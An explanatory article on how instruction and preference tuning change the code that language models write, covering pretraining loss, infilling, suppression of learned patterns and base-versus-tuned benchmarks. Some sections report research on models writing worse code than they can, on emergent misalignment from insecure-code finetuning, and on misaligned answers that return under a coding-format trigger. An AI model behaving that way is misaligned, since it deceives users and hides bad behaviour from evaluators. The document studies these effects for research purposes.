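# How alignment tuning changes the code that language models write

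## How a code model is pretrained and tuned

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text and source code, which includes both tested libraries and scripts that never worked. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any file but often fails to do what a person asks. Developers then train it further on material chosen to steer its output toward what they or their users want. This second step, called alignment tuning, produces a tuned model.

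A base model has learned many patterns, or recurring ways of writing code, some useful and some harmful. Tuning might remove a pattern, so that the model would have to relearn it to produce it again. It might instead suppress the pattern, which stays in the model but appears less often or only under certain prompts. It might also make a useful pattern easier for the model to produce. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what each stage of training pushes the model toward.

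### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or bits of punctuation. At each position $t$ it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum. A token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

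The formula does not depend on whether the code works. Suppose the opening line of a function that averages a list occurs many times in the training data, and that in 30 percent of cases the programmer forgot that the list might be empty. If the model gives the forgetful version probability $q$, its average loss at that point is $-0.3\log q - 0.7\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.3$. The best possible predictor therefore repeats the mistake as often as programmers made it, and a model that always wrote the careful version would have a much higher loss. Users can push the output toward more likely tokens by lowering a setting called temperature, which helps when the careful version is also the common one. The 30 percent is an average over many files. If the earlier functions in a file are sloppy, the next one is more likely to be sloppy too, so the best predictor gives the forgetful version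 a higher probability there.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an OpenAI model trained in this way on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The researchers filtered out files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but none of these filters tested whether the code was correct.

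### Filling a gap

An editor's autocomplete usually has code on both sides of the cursor, but a model trained strictly from left to right can use only the code before it. The usual fix is to rearrange some of the training files. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that splits a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, puts a special marker token before each piece, and moves the middle to the end, followed by an end marker. The model trains on the whole rearranged sequence with the ordinary next-token loss. To fill a gap, the editor sends the prefix and suffix with their markers, then the middle marker. The model generates code until it produces the end marker, a sign that the new code has joined up with the suffix.

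Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranging half of the documents. The rearrangement did not harm ordinary left-to-right prediction. Adding infilling later, by finetuning a finished model, took a lot of extra computation to reach a similar level. Later developers kept the method and varied the format. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) puts the prefix first, while *Seed-Coder* (2025) puts the suffix first and reports that this worked slightly better. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two formats, one that places the markers inside a chat message and one that writes the change as a search-and-replace edit, and reports better results from the second.

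Infilling is a pretrained skill that depends on a particular input layout, which looks nothing like a chat request. Training a model on one format can make it worse at the other. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave already tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters another round of infilling training. The models became so much worse at following instructions that the researchers evaluated them only after tuning them again.

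### One request through the stages of tuning

A user might ask for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or zero if the list is empty. A base model may respond with another exercise, because requests like this often appear in lists of exercises in its training data. It may also write `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, which is common and short but crashes on an empty list.

Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the response. Chen and colleagues did this when they trained a variant of Codex on correct standalone functions. The variant solved 37.7 percent of their test problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.8 percent for Codex. The first change is that the model now answers the averaging request with a function. Whether that function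 checks for an empty list depends largely on whether the functions in the training pairs do.

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. Say a contractor sees the crashing version and a version that checks the length first, and prefers the second. In the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models, such judgments go into a reward model, a second network that gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to explain the choices according to

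$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score difference of 2 means that the better response should win about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, that grows as its probabilities move away from those it had after instruction tuning. The data sets were small by the standards of pretraining: about 13,000 requests with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. What the reward model learned was thus a noisy record of what some forty people liked, and a person can like a program without running it.

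Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on the pairs themselves, with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the starting model for comparison:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

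averaged over all pairs. At the outset the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$. It falls as the careful function gains probability relative to the crashing one, each measured against its own starting point. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues use coding to explain why anyone would want this. A coding assistant should understand common mistakes in order to correct them, yet write the better code that may be rare in its training data. On that account the aim was never to erase the bad patterns.

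Reinforcement learning on tests scores programs by running them instead of asking people to judge them. The model writes several programs for one problem, and a harness runs each of them against a set of tests. In the standard version, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes each program's score by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model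 learns nothing from the problem.

An obvious fix is to give partial credit, but this can reward the wrong program. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, and each is run on ten tests, one of which uses an empty list. Four programs pass all ten, eleven crash on the empty list and earn 0.9, and one fails everything. The average reward is about 0.87, so the crashing version scores above average and training makes it more likely. Li and colleagues found that such pass-rate rewards did not reliably beat all-or-nothing rewards in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, partly because the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. The choice of tests matters just as much. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a useful suite as sound, meaning that the reference solution passes, and discriminating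 enough to expose plausible wrong programs. If no test uses an empty list, the careful function and the crashing one earn the same reward, so training does not favor the careful one.

### Where a restriction sits

A company may want its assistant never to call `eval`, a Python function that executes whatever text it receives. It can train the model on preference pairs in which the program without `eval` is the preferred one. This stores the restriction in the model's weights, so it is present in every conversation. The company can instead write the ban into the prompt, where it applies only while it remains in the text. Or it can run a separate program that scans finished code and blocks any that contains the call, which leaves the model as likely to write `eval` as before.

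Training has a longer-lasting effect than prompting, and it also changes a model's predictions in a different way. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with counting in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A model that finds the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model finetuned on those same numbers and then given an empty prompt will not begin with 64, because finetuning changed what kind of text it expects in general but gave it no information about its current place in the sequence. Prompted behaviour can still be moved into the weights, however. Askell and colleagues did this by training models to give, without a prompt, the predictions they had given with it.

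Commercial services combine these layers. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) lists content filters and monitoring for misuse alongside training, and calls reliable refusal an open research problem. A customer who notices that an assistant never produces a certain call usually cannot tell which layer prevents it. With open weights, a researcher can leave out the prompt and the filter and compare the base model with the tuned one, so open models are the natural choice for controlled studies.

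### Measuring whether the code works

Functional correctness means that a program does what someone asked, which researchers usually judge by running tests. Chen and colleagues argued for this measure over the older one, comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

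Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly $k$ programs and looking would give an erratic figure, so they draw a larger number $n$ (200 in their case), count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no working one. With $n = 10$, $c = 3$ and $k = 5$ there are 252 selections, of which 21 consist of failures only, so pass@5 is 0.917. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.832, and Chen and colleagues showed that it comes out too low on average.

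The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 28.8 percent and a pass@100 of 72.3 percent. For many problems, it could produce a working program but usually did not. Pass@1 is therefore the better guide to what a user will get, and pass@k at large $k$ is the better guide to what the model can produce. Temperature complicates comparisons because the best setting depends on $k$. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. The variant trained on correct functions did best at slightly higher temperatures than plain Codex, possibly because its output was less varied.

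### The Codex alignment experiment

In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues asked whether the model writes the best code it can, and they expected that it does not. They wrote that it is unclear whether such a model has intentions at all, but that its training objective makes it better described as continuing text than as helping a user. On that view, a model given confused or insecure code would continue it with more of the same, even if it could write better code in other circumstances.

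To test this, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character, for each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then tested Codex models of various sizes on 158 problems. Each problem was preceded by three worked examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none, and some runs added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2. The models produced worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened with model size. The instruction helped a little. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than with correct ones.

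Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, although it is capable of producing the preferred output and of distinguishing the situations that call for each. A model counts as capable of something if a better prompt, or finetuning on far less data than pretraining used, could bring it out. The claim that Codex could produce the preferred output is well supported, since the same models wrote better code after correct examples. The claim that it could distinguish the situations is weaker, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that a little finetuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the models did worse only because the input was unusual, but thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains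 many bugs like those in the prompts.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" defines an aligned code model as one that always writes the best code it can, does not "deliberately" (the paper's quotation marks) introduce bugs, and follows the user's instructions. The paper studied base models of at most 12 billion parameters in 2021, before any preference tuning. It is still a useful description of the problem that tuning is supposed to solve, which is that a model has learned the good pattern but the context leads it to produce the bad one.

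### The alignment tax

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the possibility that aligned models are less capable than raw ones. They tested for this on coding, among other tasks. They gave models a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, then tested them on HumanEval and a second collection of Python problems. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. But a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might lead to a larger alignment tax.

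Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made their models worse than the untuned GPT-3 at several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. None of the regressions they named was in coding. Mixing pretraining data back into the tuning reversed much of the decline. Lowe and Leike, describing the same models, suggested that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that are hard to reach by prompting, since it used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of pretraining and could teach little that was new. Tuning can unlock some abilities in a model while weakening others, and Wang and colleagues measured something close to this in code. They further trained an already tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion parameters to work as an agent that repairs real software projects. Its success rate on such repairs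 rose from 4.0 to 26.2 percent, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, fell from 37.2 to 24.1 percent.

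## What it means for tuning to suppress a pattern

After Wang and colleagues trained a model to repair software projects, it solved fewer self-contained programming problems. The training may have destroyed part of the model's ability to solve them, or the model may have stopped using that ability in its answers. Either change would lower the test score.

### Four possible outcomes

Python programmers can put a number into a sentence in several ways. Older code often uses `"%d files" % n`, while newer code uses an f-string, `f"{n} files"`. A base model's training data contains many examples of both forms. Suppose its developers then tune it on examples that contain only f-strings, and the older form disappears from its answers.

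Tuning may have removed the older form altogether, or only suppressed it. A suppressed form can still appear in three ways. The model may write it once in a thousand answers, whatever the prompt. It may write it only when the prompt format changes, for example when it continues a plain file instead of answering a chat request. Or it may write it only in certain contexts, such as a file that already uses the older form throughout. That last result would suit a programmer who maintains old software, but not a company that wants its assistant never to call a dangerous function.

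Even an untrained network has a tiny chance of producing any given program, so removing a pattern cannot mean reducing its probability to exactly zero. Removal is also a matter of degree. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making a trained model forget something, distinguishes suppressing a behaviour, which may leave the knowledge in the parameters, from weakening the model's internal representations, which may still allow partial recovery. It classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression.

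### What each test can show

The simplest test is to draw more samples. If a model writes the older form once in a thousand answers, there is a 95 percent chance that 3,000 answers will include it at least once. If 200 answers contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), researchers trained a model to unlearn coding, measured a pass@1 of zero on a set of basic Python problems, and took this as near-complete removal of the ability. The result shows that the model almost never solved those problems when asked in that way, but not how much of the ability another prompt or a little retraining would restore.

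When a pattern does appear, its origin can also be ambiguous. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn well-known algorithms, then tested them on problems that call for those algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms without hints, but no model recovered any of the six harder ones. The easier ones may have survived the unlearning, or the models may have worked them out afresh, and more samples would not show which happened.

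The natural way to test for a pattern that depends on format or context is to change the prompt, for example by presenting the request as an unfinished file or putting old-style code above the cursor. If the pattern appears, the model can produce it, but it may be copying examples from the old-style code in the prompt. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that never learned the pattern. If the pattern does not appear, the researcher has learned only that these prompts failed to elicit it.

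Researchers test whether tuning removed a pattern by measuring how fast the model relearns it. They train the tuned model on examples of the pattern and compare its progress with that of a model that never had it. Faster progress suggests that the tuned model retained some trace of the pattern. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a retrained model as the proper comparison, and reports that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content even when the new training data did not include it.

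Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *DETER* (2026), researchers suppressed medical text in some models during pretraining and filtered it out of the training data of others. They measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the prediction loss of a model pretrained on everything. The suppressed models needed more than the filtered ones, so training against a subject made it harder to learn than leaving it out. At the largest size, the suppressed models also needed nearly fourteen times as much as models treated with a standard unlearning method after pretraining. A model can evidently be slow to relearn a pattern because training pushed it away from that pattern, and not only because the pattern is gone.

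A researcher with both sets of weights can also move the tuned model's weights part of the way back toward the base model's. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model of 4 billion parameters that became better at medical questions after finetuning but much worse at mathematical reasoning. Moving its weights back recovers lost behaviour with little computation, but it also undoes the tuning. Recovery shows that the weight changes caused the loss, but not that the tuned model still contained the pattern, since moving all the way back yields the base model, which had it.

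### How long a suppressed pattern survives

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked suppression and removal separately. They trained small transformers, with 12.6 million parameters, on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. In the main experiment, the grammar had six ways to expand each symbol, and they then finetuned the models on sequences that used only three.

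The deleted rules soon fell from half of all rules used in the models' output to nearly none. Yet when deleted rules appeared in the preceding text, the models could still predict the next token nearly as well as the grammar allowed. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

Suppressing a rule and losing its representation have different causes. The finetuning data consistently push the model away from using the deleted rules, so the weights move a distance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ times the number of steps $t$. Nothing in the data pushes the model to forget what those rules mean, but random variation between training batches still moves the weights. These small movements partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to suppress a rule should therefore be proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose its representation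 to $1/\eta^2$. Experiments at three learning rates matched this prediction. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as long and losing the representation takes a hundred times as long, so there is a much longer period when the pattern is absent from the output but still present in the model.

During that period, changing the prompt did not bring the deleted rules back. When Luo and colleagues gave the models half a sequence containing deleted rules, the models completed it almost entirely with permitted ones. Relearning was a better test. In the one run they tested, the network relearned the rules at the three higher levels faster than an untrained network learned them. It relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than an untrained network, because it first had to undo the suppression. Once the representations had decayed, only the highest-level rules were still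 faster to relearn.

The researchers found a similar sequence in a model with 34 million parameters that they trained on mixed English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100 of the English-only training. Until about step 100, it recovered French almost at once when French text returned to the training data. From about step 1,000, it needed nearly as much training to recover French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. Continued training can therefore turn suppression into something close to removal.

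The evidence for code is much thinner. Luo and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on about 835,000 Python files, after converting either all indentation to four spaces or all string formatting to f-strings. They saw a similar separation only "in limited cases", and they ran their relearning tests only on the grammar and bilingual models. They connect their results to earlier findings on language models, including those of Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, where abilities that finetuning had suppressed came back under alternative prompts or could still be recovered from hidden representations. According to Luo and colleagues' explanation, those models were in the period between the two changes. Tuned models can also retain passages of their training text, and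 language models reproduce some text verbatim, as Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

### Patterns that return with the right context

Some suppressed behaviour comes back when the prompt resembles the data the model learned it from. In the best-documented case, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

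One natural remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conditional misalignment*, training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models looked well aligned on a standard set of eight questions, none of which asked for anything harmful. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mix, the rates were 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

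Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate under the coding instruction fell to 0.41 percent, still about ten times its rate without the instruction. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on requests that explicitly asked for vulnerable code for teaching purposes looked aligned on the plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that wording.

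These experiments show that a model can behave well on standard prompts and still misbehave often in one kind of context. They are less direct evidence about ordinary code tuning, because the bad behaviour came from finetuning rather than pretraining, and the researchers counted misaligned answers to general questions rather than vulnerabilities in programs.

### The best result that tuning can reach

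The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, explains why suppression is the expected outcome. Many versions of reinforcement learning on tests use the same objective. Take a single request. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to a program $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after tuning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

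$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve this by moving the reward inside the logarithm. Since $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$,

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

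The terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best tuned model therefore multiplies each program's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

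Suppose a base model writes secure, working code 30 percent of the time, insecure but working code 60 percent and broken code 10 percent. Secure, working code earns a reward of 1, and the rest earns 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the secure share by $e^2$, or about 7.39. This turns 0.3 into 2.22, and dividing by the new total of 2.92 gives a secure share of 76 percent.

| | Base model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
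|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 30% | 76% | 99.99% |
| Insecure but working | 60% | 21% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Broken | 10% | 3% | 1 in 66,000 |

Lowering $\beta$ makes insecure code very rare but never brings it to zero. At a rate of 1 in 11,000, a service that handled a million such requests would return about 90 insecure programs.

Insecure code also remains six times as common as broken code, because both earn the same reward. Likewise, if five in six of the secure programs use a popular library and the rest use an obscure one, that proportion stays the same while both kinds become more common. At this optimum, then, tuning does not suppress any pattern that earns the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the result of sampling from the base model and discarding every program that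 fails.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the starting model. Dymetman calculates that a model with a 10 percent pass rate needs a $\beta$ of 0.23 to reach 90 percent, while one that starts at 50 percent can reach it with 0.45. Two laboratories that use the same penalty on different base models may therefore suppress failing code to very different degrees.

### Why real training departs from the optimum

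The derivation allows any distribution over programs, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. The model generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot check the match, but it can still get a high reward by repeating a single symbol. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97 percent on just one of them. The other six valid sequences, which hold about half of the probability in the ideal solution, had almost no probability left. A large language model is far less restricted than this toy model, but it too can memorise one good answer more easily than it can keep many good answers in their original proportions.

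Some developers drop the penalty. The average reward then depends only on how often the model succeeds, so a model that always writes the same correct program scores as well as one that writes a hundred different correct programs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which training without the penalty leaves the model using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example above, the model would stop using the obscure library, even though programs that use it earn full reward.

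In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of narrowing in models they had pretrained themselves. The pretraining data contained school mathematics problems with solutions in three formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning on correct answers, a 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to one of the code formats within a single pass over the training problems. With a penalty ten times stronger, the model kept some ordinary-language answers at about the same pass@1. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture moved toward ordinary language instead.

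The format that came to dominate during training was usually the most accurate one, but not always. In one mixture, the 150-million-parameter model began with 62 percent of its answers in one code format and 28 percent in a second, and training moved it to the second, more accurate format. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar split, and the second format was again more accurate, but training moved the model to the first and overall accuracy fell. Tuning suppressed the better pattern in this case even though the reward correctly marked every answer.

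Even perfect training would leave a gap between the tuned model's output and human writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates training errors from the difference between the objective's optimum and human responses. More data can reduce training errors under suitable conditions, but the other difference can remain however much data there is.

The view of tuning as reweighting finished patterns has limits. In controlled experiments for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning combined small steps from pretraining into shortcuts that the base model did not have ready-made, but it did so reliably only when pretraining had organised those steps into short chains. The optimum still describes this case, since the base model gives every sequence some probability, but it explains little about how training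 reaches a sequence that the base model would almost never have produced.

### Whether suppression lowers quality

There is a simple argument that tuning must make code worse. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing every common pattern. Tuning makes some of these patterns more likely, and because probabilities sum to one, the others become less likely. Some of those were useful, so quality falls.

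The account of pretraining is roughly right, but it gives no reason to regret losing an average pattern. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) points out that some common patterns are buggy or outdated. Much tuning is meant to suppress those patterns.

The step about probabilities applies to one prompt at a time. If f-strings become more common in answers to chat requests, something else must become less common in those answers, but it may be the extra exercises that base models tend to write rather than any code. The older form need not become less common when the model continues a plain file. If it does, the reason is that the same weights serve both prompts. Lin makes the general point that tuning alters the weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills rather than adding a detachable filter. *UNBIND* (2026), which presents a method for making code models forget particular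 programs, likewise warns that the representations behind an unwanted program may also support programs that a developer wants to keep.

The reward largely determines whether useful patterns become less likely. If a security scanner gave out the rewards in the earlier example, it would reward broken programs along with secure ones, because it finds no vulnerabilities in them. With $\beta = 0.5$, secure code would rise from 30 to 62 percent, but broken code would rise from 10 to 21 percent, so the share of programs that work at all would fall from 90 to 79 percent. This would help a user who needs code that is both secure and working, but hurt one who wants a quick script for private use and does not care about security.

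This example also shows that the argument leaves out the useful patterns that tuning brings out. Even if every premise holds, quality falls only if the useful patterns that tuning suppresses outweigh these gains. The gains can be large, as they were for Codex after training on correct functions. When training brings both a large gain and a large loss, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model's purpose determines which matters more.

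The size of the loss also depends on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters under many settings and found that drops in different earlier abilities were highly correlated. That looks more like general damage to the weights than like particular patterns being displaced by competing ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, higher learning rates could improve the new skill but caused substantial losses in other abilities. Probabilities sum to one at any learning rate, so that constraint cannot explain why the losses depend on the rate.

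## Correctness after instruction tuning and preference tuning

Developers of open code models often release a base model alongside a tuned version of it. Running both on the same problems is the most direct way to see how tuning changed the correctness of their code. The comparison is rough because developers rarely disclose everything they did between the two releases, but it can be made on models at least a hundred times larger than those Luo and colleagues trained on their artificial grammar.

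### Infilling losses and completion gains

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three of DeepSeek-Coder in this way, and called the losses they found the "instruction-tuning tax". They tested the models on infilling, using prompts with the marker tokens from pretraining, and on completion, where a model continues a function or method given its beginning and a written description of what the code should do.

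Three of the tests involve infilling. HumanEval Infilling removes single lines from the solutions to HumanEval problems. SAFIM removes blocks, conditions and library calls from programs in four languages. The third removes single lines from ClassEval, a set of 100 hand-written Python classes, and counts an answer as right only if it matches the original line exactly. The completion tests are BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use many software libraries, and a second ClassEval test, in which the model writes whole methods. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on its first attempt, before and after tuning.

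| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
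| DeepSeek 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1 | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 27.2 → 28.3 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

The tuned model did worse in 18 of the 21 infilling comparisons and better in all 14 completion comparisons. Qwen 14B, for example, lost 18 points on HumanEval Infilling and gained almost 6 on BigCodeBench.

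Larger models did not consistently lose less from tuning. On SAFIM, the loss grew with size in both families, and the largest DeepSeek model fell from 64 percent to 11 percent. On ClassEval infilling, the DeepSeek losses shrank almost to zero as size increased, and the Qwen losses were also smaller in the larger models. The two benchmarks therefore suggest opposite predictions for a model ten times larger.

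Chang and colleagues suggest that tuned models have come to rely more on natural language and less on the surrounding code. That may be part of the explanation, but their infilling problems also contained comments or docstrings. The tasks also differ in that infilled code must stop exactly where the existing code resumes, while a completion has no code after it.

### Checking the scores against the problem counts

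The scores in the table need checking before anyone relies on them, and the study includes the data to do so. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues also counted the problems that only the base model solved and those that only the tuned model solved. The difference between these counts, divided by the total number of problems, should equal the change in score. For Qwen 14B on HumanEval Infilling, the base model alone solved 200 problems and the tuned model alone solved 10. That is a net loss of 190 out of 1,033, or 18.4 points, which matches the drop in score exactly.

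For DeepSeek 1.3B on the same test, the score falls from 62.0 to 24.1. But according to the counts, the tuned model lost 48 problems and gained 103, which would be an improvement of about 5 points. A fall of 38 points would require at least 391 lost problems, so the scores and the counts cannot describe the same set of outputs.

The 6.7B DeepSeek model has the same problem. Its score falls by 21 points, while the counts favour the tuned model by 81 to 37. On BigCodeBench, the scores of the two larger DeepSeek models rise slightly while the counts slightly favour the base models, but neither difference is statistically significant. In the other 31 of the 35 comparisons, the scores and counts agree on the direction of the change. One possible cause of the mismatches is that the scores and counts come from different versions of the output cleanup. Before running the outputs, the researchers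 stripped stray whitespace, a step they describe as particularly important for DeepSeek-Coder.

The large fall on HumanEval Infilling for the small DeepSeek model is therefore not safe to cite. The SAFIM losses are much more reliable. DeepSeek 33B lost 9,744 problems and gained 238, a net drop of 53.6 points, which is close to the 53.2-point drop in its scores. However, the study misprints the SAFIM change for DeepSeek 1.3B as −20.38 percent in a column of relative changes. A fall from 47.5 to 26.8 is a relative loss of 43.5 percent, and the printed number is close to the loss in percentage points.

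### Wrong code and stray output

Suppose a code editor prompts a tuned model for the one missing line in a function that averages a list. The model may respond with the entire function. The code is correct, but inserting it into the gap breaks the file, and a test fails just as it would if the model had divided by the wrong number.

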